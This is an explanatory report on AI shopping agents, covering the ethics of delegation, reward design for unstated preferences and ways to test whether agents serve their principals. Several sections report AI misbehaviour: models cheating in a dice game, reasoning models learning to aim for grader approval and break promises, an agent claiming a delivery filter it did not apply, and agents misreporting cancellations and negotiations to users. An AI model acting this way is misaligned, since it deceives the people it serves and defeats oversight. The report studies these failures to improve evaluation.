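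Buying a cheap shirt is morally different from misreporting a die roll, however, because the misreport is plainly a lie, while the purchase is legal and its effect on workers is uncertain. Shoppers also have less restraint for delegation to weaken. In the dice game, 95% of people were honest when they acted for themselves, but in the jeans experiment, most people avoided the ethical question even when choosing for themselves. Köbis and colleagues point out that their games also had no social component, so the games can't show what happens when a shopper knows the seller.

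Other experiments on delegation had mixed results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people sharing out money tended to pick human agents who would give away the least. In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose agents by their records preferred dishonest ones. Developers of shopping agents could face similar pressure if customers judge the agents by the savings and never ask where the savings came from.

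On this evidence, delegation probably does the most moral damage when the instruction is vague and the principal can claim not to have known what would follow. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make this easy. Their advice counts against a shopping app switch labeled only "lowest price". If the label also listed what the agent would stop checking, the principal would find it harder to claim ignorance.

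### What an agent may add unasked

An agent that buys certified coffee on good evidence that its principal wants it is only doing its job. The dispute is about whether the agent may give ethical concerns more weight than the evidence suggests its principal would.

A strictly neutral agent would not spend a principal's money on the agent's or developer's own values, because the principal is paying and people disagree in good faith about such things as whether boycotting a factory helps its workers. The scale of these systems strengthens the argument. If a developer's agent placed ten million coffee orders a year and spent an extra $3 on each to serve the developer's values, it would redirect $30 million that customers hadn't chosen to spend that way. But neutrality is hard to practise when the agent doesn't know the principal's view. Many agents would then give ethics a weight of zero, which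 favours whichever seller cuts the most corners. It would be more faithful to neutrality to use the agent's best estimate of how much the principal cares about ethics, which is rarely zero. Even so, a strictly neutral agent would help a principal who wanted to do serious harm.

Most people would therefore accept a minimum standard under which the agent refuses to buy illegal goods or take part in serious harm to others. The people harmed have no say in the instruction, and many human agents would refuse too, as they did in the dice game. Deciding what this standard rules out is harder. It clearly rules out a stolen bicycle, but an agent usually sees only a $900 bicycle on sale for $150 with no receipt. Some people would also rule out eggs from caged hens.

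Floors are also hard to build. In the dice game, reminding the models that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity did little to reduce cheating, except with GPT-4. The other three mostly kept cheating under every safeguard except an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. A shopping agent that needed such specific bans would need a long list of them, placed where the principal might be able to delete them. The models evaded tax less readily than they misreported die rolls, perhaps because tax evasion is a familiar offence, so a floor may work best for well-known wrongs.

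A floor doesn't help an agent choose between two legal bags of coffee. Some would have the agent disclose the ethical difference and then buy whichever the principal wants. This respects the principal's judgement, and Reczek and colleagues recommend putting ethical information at the point of purchase because people often use it when they see it. But some people don't want the information. In a survey of 1,000 people in Oklahoma, described in Lusk's *Willful Ignorance* (2017), about a third chose to look at a blank screen instead of a picture of how farmers house pregnant pigs. The information's effect may also be brief. Epperson and Gerster (2026), in *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, found that people who preferred to avoid free evidence about farming responded to it especially strongly, but their response disappeared within two weeks.

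People's wish to avoid ethical information isn't always firm. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019), in *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance*, found that people would pay to stay ignorant, but that demand for ignorance fell by about 50 percent when a small reward for it became a small cost. That is a reason to ask people once whether they want ethical information instead of assuming they don't. Disclosure will still steer the principal to some extent, because the agent chooses which concerns to mention, such as wages but not carbon emissions. The principal also can't rely on the agent's own account of its ethics, because agents have talked about sustainability and then bought the item with the bigger discount.

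The most ambitious position is that the agent should buy the more ethical product unless the principal objects. Supporters can point out that some people care about an issue but avoid reading about it. A default would let them act on their values without doing that reading, and green defaults in electricity have changed far more purchases than information usually does. The objection is that the agent would be spending other people's money on a guess about their values. Many buyers of the cheaper coffee in the grocery experiment wouldn't pay an extra dollar for fair trade, and an agent with this default would keep spending that dollar of their money until they noticed.

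This objection is much weaker when the ethical option costs no more and is otherwise just as good. An agent could reasonably use certification to break such a tie, provided it tells the principal about the rule and lets them turn it off. If the certified bag costs $3 more, or means leaving a roaster the principal likes, the agent needs some sign that the principal wants it. A single remark about farmers' pay justifies mentioning the bag and its price, but not buying it.

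## Training agents to serve unstated preferences

A developer who wants an agent to mention the certified bag without buying it has to train the model to do that, and there are three main methods. In imitation learning, the model copies records of successful shopping by people or by a stronger model. In preference tuning, it sees pairs of responses to the same request and learns to produce the kind that a judge preferred. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward, and the factors it omits affect what the model learns as much as the factors it includes.

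### What the usual reward checks

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated shop from 1.18 million Amazon products and paid people to write 12,087 instructions, each describing a target product. When the agent buys something, it receives

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if within budget) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

An attribute is a property such as "waterproof", an option is a size or colour, and a product of the wrong type gets a lower score. A jacket of the right type that has three of four requested attributes and one of two requested options, and fits the budget, scores 5/7, or 0.71. The best trained agent met every requirement 29% of the time, compared with about 10% for buying the first search result and about 60% for skilled human shoppers.

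If the coffee instruction asks for 1 kg at no more than $25, all three bags earn the full reward of 1. The formula doesn't favour the cheapest, because $14 and $22 both fit the budget. Since the rewards are equal, training on them doesn't correct any bias the model already had toward low prices or high ratings. It also gives the agent no reason to ask about the roaster, and if questions are penalised at all, the agent learns not to ask.

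### Rewards based on a hidden profile

One training method gives each simulated shopper preferences that the instruction omits, and rewards the agent for satisfying those too. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with products from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and 4,726 invented user profiles. In some tasks, the agent reads the profile and a single instruction. In others, it must also question a shopper, played by a language model, who starts with a vague request and reveals details only when asked.

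The researchers compared WebShop's reward with a stricter one that multiplies the shares of requirements met. The jacket above would earn 0.75 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.375 instead of 0.71, so an agent gains less by doing well on easy requirements and ignoring a hard one. The stricter reward generally worked better. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, bought exactly the right product after training with the stricter reward.

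| Training | Profile and one instruction | Profile and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 14% |
| Imitation of successful GPT-4.1 runs | 31% | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 28% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 57% | 34% |

GPT-5 scored 36% and 24% without special training. Imitation taught the small model to carry out a shopping task but did little to reduce its errors in using the profile. Those errors fell mainly with reinforcement learning.

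The 57% probably overstates the method's performance. Real profiles are private, so a language model drafted each profile from the target product and human annotators revised it. The agent was therefore learning to identify a product from a description written with that product in mind, which gave it clues that a real purchase history doesn't contain.

Other hidden-profile tests are stricter. *Shopping Companion* (2026) counts a recommendation as successful only if it meets every stated need and every preference in the agent's memory of the user. *EComAgentBench* (2026) spreads the requirements across the request, a saved profile and the answers to follow-up questions, and an agent that misses one attribute fails the whole case. Such scoring gives the agent a strong reason to find out what the user wants, but it also turns every preference into a requirement. If the coffee buyer's profile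 mentioned a liking for fair trade, Option C would become the only right answer, even though the label is worth just $2 to them. To learn trade-offs, an agent needs a reward that reflects how much each preference matters.

### Real purchases as the answer key

Shops can train agents on their customers' real purchases instead of inventing customers. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained an agent called LOFA on 6,303 conversations that ended in a purchase at the Chinese retailer JD.com. The reward depends on where the agent ranks the product the customer bought: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0 for any place outside the top ten. Training with this reward raised the share of cases in which the purchased product came first from 27% to 41%, while imitating good past conversations raised it only to 29%.

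LOFA also learns from complaints. It gives a copy of the model the customer's next message, then trains the original model to respond more like that copy. A language model judged that in about two-thirds of the 8,249 usable examples, the customer had to spell out something the agent could have inferred from their profile, the context or common sense. This is a rough measure of how often current agents miss such preferences.

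Purchase records can train the grader that scores an agent's responses, as well as the agent itself. In *E-GenRM*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced purchases on Taobao back through the searches and comparisons that preceded them, with an average of 162 events per purchase. They used these histories to train a grader to list what seems to matter to a shopper, weight each criterion and score two candidate responses. The final stage of training emphasised pairs in which both responses met the stated requirements and differed only in how well they matched personal preferences, such as style or brand. This stage included only 135 of these hard examples, but the smaller version of the grader then agreed with experts 79% of the time, compared with 74% after ordinary further training.

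Much less of that improvement carried over to the shopping agent. Reinforcement learning with the larger version of the grader raised the agent's score for personal fit from 0.486 to 0.529 and its score for general response quality from 0.781 to 0.879. Using an expert-calibrated Gemini model as the judge instead gave almost the same personal fit, 0.528. Preference tuning with the new grader reached only 0.505. In a 14-day live test, satisfaction rose by 2.3 percentage points, but that figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from better personal fit.

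Rewards based on purchases have the same faults as purchase histories, in which gifts and habits can look like preferences. LOFA's ranking reward and E-GenRM's histories also use only shopping that ended in a purchase, so neither contains cases where the right decision was to buy nothing. Better data analysis won't fill this gap, and a shop has little commercial reason to add such cases.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

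A developer can also accept that the reward will be incomplete and train the agent not to take it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated goal as evidence about the true one, which the agent should read in light of the situations its author had in mind:

P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour the stated goal produces in those situations)

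β measures how good the author is at writing goals. The agent applies Bayes' rule to work back from the stated goal to the probable true ones.

In the researchers' test, a designer who has never considered lava tells a simulated robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. On a new map that contains lava, a robot that follows this goal literally may drive through it. The old maps had no lava, so a goal that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour there. The designer's failure to mention lava is therefore not evidence that it is harmless. A robot that accounts for this and plans for the worst plausible case drives around the lava.

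Suppose a coffee buyer who cares about none of the extras wrote "buy the cheapest" when every seller delivered reliably. The agent can't tell from this instruction how much a lost parcel would cost the buyer, which could equally well be $0, $20 or $60. Then option A appears, with its 10% chance of failure. If the agent averages over the three figures, A is worth $13.33 and B $10.73, so it buys A. In the worst case, where a lost parcel costs $60, A is worth $10.00 and B $10.40, so a cautious agent buys B.

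The method needs no further data from the buyer, but it needs a record of what was on sale when they wrote the instruction. A robot using it avoided lava reliably when it could sense the terrain type directly, and less well when a classifier could mistake lava for the target. The method's main fault is that it avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold in the researchers' example. A shopping agent built this way might never try a new roaster, however good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

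In an assistance game, the agent and the user share one reward, but only the user knows what it depends on, so asking clarifying questions can increase the reward. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts this with tuning on human ratings of single replies, which discourages a model from asking or hedging. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define the reward as the value of the final result under the user's hidden intent, minus penalties for making the user read questions, write answers or receive the wrong action. Without training for the household tasks, their agent satisfied about 6 percentage points more preferences than one that always asked.

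These agents depend on an accurate model of how people respond. The household agent considers a small set of possible intents that a language model proposes, and if the true intent isn't among them, its questions may not help identify what the person wants. Training is also hard. In a Minecraft building game, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm easily built houses when given the plan but struggled without it.

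### A reward for the coffee order

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) uses a simple reward for question answering: accuracy, minus a cost for each clarifying question and each word. A purchasing agent needs one more term, because some purchases are final:

reward = value to the hidden user − cost of questions − penalty for a mistake the user can't undo

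To see what each term does, suppose training draws its simulated users from three kinds of coffee buyer. Half are like the original principal, 20% have the same tastes but would pay $7 for the certification, and 30% care about none of the extras. The agent can't see which kind it has. It can find out by asking a question that shows all three bags, but the interruption costs the user $2. A purchase counts as a mistake if it leaves the user at least $3 worse off than the best bag would, and a mistake that is also final carries a $10 penalty. If the agent hands the choice back, the user picks the best bag but spends $3.33 worth of time shopping.

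| What the agent does | Value only | Value and question cost | All three terms, final sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys A | $14.00 | $14.00 | $7.00 |
| Buys B | $15.70 | **$15.70** | $12.70 |
| Buys C | $13.00 | $13.00 | $5.00 |
| Asks, then buys the best bag | **$16.86** | $14.86 | **$14.86** |
| Hands the choice back | $13.53 | $13.53 | $13.53 |

With the first term alone, the agent learns to keep asking questions as long as any answer might help. Adding the term that discourages questions makes the agent buy B without asking. With the penalty added as well, it asks only when the sale is final. If it can't reach the user, it leaves the choice to them rather than risk buying B for someone who wanted plain coffee.

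The penalty is hard to set. The first term already counts the loss from a worse bag, so the $10 has to represent something extra, such as the annoyance of being stuck with it. If the penalty were below $2.80, the agent would buy B even when the sale was final. A very large penalty, or a stricter definition of a mistake, would make the agent interrupt people over trivial purchases.

### Tuning a model to one person

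The coffee reward trains one agent for everybody, which then has to work out whom it is serving. A developer could instead adjust the model to each user, but Reusens and colleagues note that fully retraining a model for every person is costly and hard to scale. They point to a cheaper method, LoRe, which represents each person's reward as a weighted mix of a few shared ones:

reward for this user = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + w₃ × r₃

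If r₁ rewards low prices, r₂ high ratings and r₃ certification, the system has to learn only three weights for a new coffee buyer, and a handful of choices may be enough. It still has to learn the shared rewards from many other people's choices. If none of these rewards values a familiar seller, no set of weights can represent the $3 this buyer would pay to stay with the roaster.

The survey by Xu and colleagues describes methods that express what is specific to each user in words. FSPO has a model write a detailed description of the user, while RLPF trains a model to write summaries that are useful in later tasks. CURIO rewards the model for working out what type of user it is talking to. People can easily read and correct descriptions, but models don't follow them consistently, especially when the preferences are uncommon, and may fall back on stereotypes.

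Placing a person's past choices in the prompt helped Claude in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, so changing the model may not be necessary. A developer should pay for a per-user model only if it performs better than this approach.

### Training on written principles

Developers can also write down how a model should infer intent, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, and train it to comply. This requires the written guidance, a varied set of requests, and a grader that scores replies against the guidance. It doesn't require data on individual users. Without such data, the training can teach an agent to look for a background standard, such as "the parcel should arrive", but not how much a particular user would pay for it.

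In a related test, Sun and colleagues at Taobao gave models acting as judges, rather than agents, one fixed set of written criteria for all shopping tasks. This raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 77% to 80% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 69% to 75%, but cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, from 55% to 41%. Written guidance seems to help models that can already apply it sensibly.

Even a capable model may learn from such training to give replies that appear to follow the principle, because graders reward them, rather than learn to follow the principle itself. Its replies would look the same in either case as long as the graders judge correctly which replies follow the principle.

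### Learning the simulator's tastes

A similar problem arises with simulated users, whose tastes may not match those of real buyers. In the coffee example, the developer chose the mix of simulated buyers. If 70% of real buyers cared about none of the extras, 20% resembled the original principal and 10% would pay $7 for certification, B would be worth $12.90 on average and A $14.00. The agent, trained on the developer's mix, would still buy B whenever the sale wasn't final, losing an average of $1.10 an order compared with buying A.

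Simulated shoppers also behave unlike real ones. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026) points out that a typical session covers dozens of screens, and that a purchase often traces back to something the shopper saw many pages earlier. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that CoPref's shoppers, who form a view after one mention and keep it, are easier to work with than real people. An agent trained on these simulated shoppers would have little reason to repeat an important fact before the final choice.

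The choice of simulator affects what the agent can learn. *UserArena* (2026) compares eight simulators in one environment. One, Shop-R1, is given the page and the shopper's earlier actions but no user profile. Another, A/B Agent, has a profile, a memory and a mechanism for fatigue. Training against a simulated shopper that never tires could teach an agent to show far too many products.

Using several simulators should help, provided they don't all misrepresent shoppers in the same way. Real records are a better check, and *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* provides 5,274. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took a smaller precaution: they gave their assistant one model of the user and had a different model play the user in tests.

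### Learning to please the grader

An agent can also learn to aim for the grader's approval itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

The researchers trained two copies of each version of the model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders prefer one coding style and users another, and the other copy's documents swapped those preferences. A model that serves users should follow the users' supposed preference in both cases, while one that seeks reward should follow the graders'. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the graders more strongly on average. When the documents instead described users and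 the developer as having opposing preferences, the results changed comparatively little over the training run.

The same method affected honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described graders as rewarding finishing the job, and 9% when they described graders as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

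The experiments used coding tasks and unfinished models, and the increase was weaker in two of the four main tests, so the results don't show that any shopping agent on sale behaves this way. But the mechanism doesn't depend on code. Højmark and colleagues argue that predicting what the grader will reward scores well in almost any task. More varied training tasks may not remove this strategy, because a model that predicts the grader correctly scores as well as one that aims to serve the user.

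Zhang and colleagues give an example of LOFA's success that shows how a shopping grader might go wrong. A customer wanted only outfits that could arrive the same day. The original agent offered sets from NASA MARVEL and PLAYBOY, among others, all marked for next-day delivery. After training, the agent said it had filtered for same-day arrival and again recommended sets from those two brands first. The language model judge counted the problem as solved. If these were the same products as before, training had taught the agent to talk about same-day delivery without providing it.

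E-GenRM includes a partial defence. During its training, a separate model checks each factual claim in the grader's assessment against the product data, and unsupported claims earn no credit. A grader trained this way should be more likely to compare "arrives today" with the listing. But the listing doesn't show how much a customer values a familiar roaster, so a developer needs evidence from after the sale, such as whether the customer returned the coffee or went back to the old one.

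## Testing whether an agent represents its principal

Returns and repeat orders reveal only the bad purchases that a principal notices. Suppose an agent buys Option A for the original coffee principal. The agent has completed the task at the lowest price, and the principal finds the coffee acceptable and gives the agent a good rating. Measures of task success, price and satisfaction would not show that Option B was the better purchase.

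Satisfaction depends on what people compare a purchase with, and someone who delegates has often seen no alternatives.

### Project Deal

Anthropic tested how well people judge their agents in Project Deal, a market it ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025 and described in April 2026. Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how their agent should negotiate. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods in person.

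The researchers also ran three parallel markets with the same people, but nobody carried out the deals made in them. The real market and one of the parallel markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

Opus negotiated better than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku.

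Participants hardly noticed the difference between the two models. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run.

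The fairness ratings support Anthropic's conclusion that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The rankings are harder to interpret because the sample was small. Of the 28 participants, 17 (61%) preferred Opus, but at least 20 would have had to favour one model for the result to be statistically significant. If the true share were 61%, a study would need about 170 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic, which made both models.

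Better prices don't prove that an agent bought the right things. One Claude agent bought its principal the same snowboard they already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modelled the person's taste so accurately from so little information. But few people want two identical snowboards, and a count of completed deals would include this purchase as a success whatever the price.

### Match rate and regret

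Two measures come closer to what a principal cares about:

match rate = decisions in which the agent picks what the principal picks alone ÷ all decisions

regret = net value of the best available option − net value of the option bought

Measuring the match rate requires the principal to choose separately from the same options. Ellis and Huang hid the purpose of this choice from principals, because they might otherwise have chosen whatever fitted their written instructions. Saracay and colleagues instead scored the shopper and the agent as a team.

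Suppose the coffee principal places ten orders. In five, all three bags are available and the principal would pick B. In the other five, the roaster has sold out of B and the principal would pick A over C, by a margin of 20 cents. The table compares three agents.

| What the agent buys | Match rate | Total spent | Average regret per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | $140 | $1.90 |
| B four times, A six times (one mistake) | 90% | $160 | $0.38 |
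| B when available, otherwise C | 50% | $205 | $0.10 |

The agent that makes one mistake has by far the best match rate, but its regret is nearly four times that of the agent that buys C whenever B has sold out. The match rate counts a 20-cent error and a $3.80 error equally. The agent with the lowest regret also spends the most.

Regret is harder to measure because nobody can look up a real person's values. A researcher can estimate it by offering the principal a choice between their own pick and the agent's pick plus some cash. If the coffee principal chooses B over A plus $3, but A plus $4 over B, the regret from buying A is between $3 and $4. Some people may choose the agent's pick even without cash, which would mean the agent found something better than they did, although a match rate would count that as a failure.

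The two measures can also reflect different goals for the agent. If the ibuprofen buyer wrongly believes that the $9 brand is stronger, an agent that buys it matches their choice perfectly, but the regret is $5 when measured by what the buyer would want if they knew the facts. Researchers therefore need to report whether they estimated the values before or after telling people the relevant facts.

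### The limit set by people's own inconsistency

Even an excellent agent won't match a person's choices every time, because people don't always give the same answer when asked again. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published studies in which people chose between pairs of options, such as political candidates or housing developments. They asked the first question again at the end, just moments later, and people gave the same answer only 77% of the time on average. None of the 9,472 respondents across the project's surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

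Suppose a person has a settled preference but gives the wrong answer with probability τ. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

If a person gives the same answer 75% of the time when asked the same question twice, their error rate τ is about 15%. An agent that knew the person's preferences perfectly would match about 85% of their choices. This is higher than 75% because only the person's errors can cause a mismatch with the agent. The calculation assumes that the person's errors are independent and that their preference doesn't change between the two answers.

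The ceiling varies with the question. When Clayton and colleagues asked simpler questions about politics twice, a week apart, between 87% and 97% of the answers agreed. People are probably closer to that level of consistency when ordering a familiar coffee for the seventh time than when choosing between two unfamiliar kettles, so a tester should measure the ceiling separately for each kind of product. Some of the data already exist in the public dataset used by *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which covers 2,058 Americans who repeated a set of experiments, including a pricing study.

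A match rate also needs a floor, because an agent can often guess right without knowing anything about the person. One way to combine the two is

share of possible gain = (match rate − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the ceiling in the lottery experiment were 85%, written instructions would have delivered 30% of the possible gain over the 65% floor (by reaching 71%), and past choices would have delivered 45% (by reaching 74%). The three-point gap between them looks more important on this scale.

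### Changing one thing at a time

A good match rate doesn't show that an agent understood its principal. The agent may buy B because of the star rating and ignore the familiar roaster. A tester can find out whether the agent responds to a hidden preference by changing only that preference.

For the coffee order, the tester could write two purchase histories that differ in one entry. In the first, the principal turned down a certified bag that cost $3 more than an otherwise identical one. In the second, they paid $7 more for it. The right purchase is B in the first case and C in the second. The tester then changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the list, and checks that the purchase stays the same. A simple score is

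responsiveness = share of purchases that change with the hidden value − share that change with the irrelevant cue

An agent that always buys A scores zero. So does an agent that picks at random, because it switches bags two-thirds of the time in both tests. The tester should also record which bag the agent switched to, since it could switch to the wrong one.

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) used this kind of design to test 17 open models in 192 booking situations, each with a control version and nine variants that each change one thing. The correct choice changes only when the user's intent does. In one variant, the user adds a requirement after the agent's first action. Agents booked the only option that met every requirement in 54% of these cases, compared with 9% in the control.

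An interruption can change an agent's behavior even if it contains nothing new, so Liu also tested a message that only repeated the original requirement. This reminder cut bookings of the cheapest option, which violated the requirement, from 14.4% to 4.2%. Without this comparison, a tester might credit the agent with understanding new information when the message had mainly made it pay attention.

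Testers should report results separately for each hidden preference, because an average can hide a failure to represent some users. In another variant, the agent's notes said that the user was undecided about a requirement and wanted the agent to ask, but agents asked only 46% of the time. Overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy rose from 51% to 67% for users who turned out not to want the feature and fell from 45% to 33% for those who did.

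Irrelevant cues had small effects in Liu's benchmark. A "Sponsored" label raised bookings of a more expensive option from 11% to 12%, and an urgency banner raised them to 14%. Liu reports that such cues made purchases of the best product collapse in *CAVEAT* (2026), which holds the user's decision fixed and varies the shop's incentives. This difference may be because Liu's users told their agents to buy the cheapest option that met the requirements. An agent without such a clear rule may be easier to steer, though Liu didn't test this. Because of this rule, the benchmark measures whether agents follow instructions under pressure more than whether they can infer what someone wants.

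The same approach can test an agent's explanations. If the agent claims it chose B because the roaster was familiar, the tester can delete the earlier orders and run the purchase again. If it still buys B, the roaster probably wasn't the deciding factor. Evidence that an agent read a profile is weaker, because *EComAgentBench* found that almost every model read the profile but many failed to use what it contained. The agent's final report needs checking too. In Liu's tests of subscription cancellations, the agent told the user it had succeeded in 184 of the 440 failed attempts on sites that obstructed cancelling.

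An agent could score well on all these tests by asking about everything, so evaluators should count unnecessary questions separately. One of Liu's simple rule-based programs got every booking right by asking before each step, but it asked 2.1 unnecessary questions per task. Another got every booking right without asking any unnecessary questions.

### How well simulated shoppers stand in for people

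Tests that change one factor at a time need simulated principals, because a researcher can't make a real person willing to pay $5 more for fair trade. Simulated principals are much less useful for measuring how well an agent serves real people.

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu et al., 2025) compared simulated customers with the people they were based on. Forty people completed a detailed survey and then shopped for two items each with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each given one person's profile, then repeated the tasks. The agents mostly agreed with their human counterparts on whether to buy, but this was an easy test because every participant found something to buy. They chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases.

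The profiles may still have been useful, since Amazon sells a huge number of monitors and the study didn't test how often a person would choose the same one twice. But the agents also clicked on more recommendations than people did, and 45% of their selections were duplicates, compared with 23% of people's. The agents rarely complained, while one human participant was frustrated that Rufus had got their gender wrong. A developer who relied on the simulated customers could have missed that problem.

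More detailed profiles help simulations predict people's survey answers, but perhaps not their purchases. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 Americans. With only demographic information, the simulations matched 60.4% of each person's answers to a social survey. Adding two-hour interviews and other survey answers raised this to 72.8%. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own answers. The extra information didn't improve predictions of what people did in economic games with real money.

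Simulated users also tend to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 service tasks. On a scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7. The simulators gave most of their information at the start, cooperated too readily and rarely objected to mistakes. This is a particular problem for testing unstated preferences, because a simulated customer that volunteers all its preferences leaves none unstated. The study also found that the automatic measure of task success was only weakly related to how people rated the service.

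The errors are larger for some groups than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a GPT-4o customer service agent with people in four countries. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for US speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. The simulated results were also further from the real ones for African American Vernacular English speakers, so a simulation-only test would have hidden much of the difference in service.

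Seshadri and colleagues found that simulations underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because they sorted tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs per task. Changing the model that played the customer also shifted the agent's success rate by as much as nine percentage points, which is enough to reverse a comparison between two similar agents.

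### When the principal is present

Agents may also behave differently when they can talk to the person they represent. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) reports 11,200 runs of seven negotiation games with eight models. In some runs, the agent received only a description of its user's preferences. In others, it had to learn them from a simulated user, whom it could consult during the negotiation and who had to approve the deal.

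Having a user present raised the payoff for the user's side by an average of 13.7%, but it also made agents more likely to misrepresent the user. The share that presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand rose from 2.9% to 17.4%. In one case, a user described a figure as a target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side the figure was "non-negotiable".

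In 14.3% of the runs with a user, the agent also misbehaved towards the user, most often by misreporting the negotiation. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", the payoff gain disappeared but the rate was still 8.6%. Misbehaviour was almost uncorrelated with the payoff, so a test that recorded only the final deal wouldn't have detected it.

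These users were simulated, and negotiation gives an agent more opportunity to bluff than choosing from a list of fixed prices. Still, the results are a reason to test an agent both with and without access to its principal. Project Deal tested agents only without that access, since they never checked back with anyone.

### A test with real principals

A full test could start with 600 adults in six groups of 100, such as three age bands of people who grew up speaking English and three of people who didn't. If people's match rates have a standard deviation of 14 points, each group's average will have a margin of error of about 3 points.

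The test should cover purchases that pose different problems. Coffee would test brand loyalty, painkillers would test whether people pay extra for identical products, and kettles would test how much people value durability. The choice of a sweater depends on taste, and a cheap phone charger from an unknown seller may be dangerous. Every page should also include an option to buy nothing.

In the first session, participants share their purchase histories and write a short instruction for each category, as they would for an assistant. They then choose for themselves from 20 pages of products, without knowing that their choices will be used to score an agent. At the end, they see five of the pages again in a different order, and how consistently they choose sets the ceiling on agent scores for each group. To make the choices matter, each participant has $40 to spend and receives one randomly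 selected purchase, either their own or an agent's, along with any money left over.

The agents then shop from the same 20 pages, once with the purchase history and once without it. Two weeks later, half the participants in each group answer an agent's questions while it makes some of the purchases again. Everyone then chooses between their own picks and the agents', with different amounts of cash attached, without being told who chose which. Researchers would report match rate, regret and unnecessary questions for each group and category, and compare the agents' messages with the logs. Separate tests with simulated principals, changing one factor at a time, could show why an agent makes mistakes.

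Paying every participant for an hour at $15.50, the rate Sun and colleagues paid, would cost $9,300. The products and leftover money would cost another $24,000. Testing three models would take 72,000 purchases, which would cost $7,200 at an assumed 10 cents each. The total is about $40,500, before staff time and the cost of building the shop.

The test would still miss a lot. People willing to share their purchase histories may not be typical, and two weeks is too short to learn whether a kettle lasts. The $40 limit excludes insurance and holidays, where a bad purchase can cost far more. The sellers are also fixed, so the test can't show what happens once they learn how agents choose. A model update can change what an agent buys, so developers would have to repeat the agents' part of the test after each update. They could reuse the participants' choices if those choices stayed out of the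 training data and the products stayed on sale.
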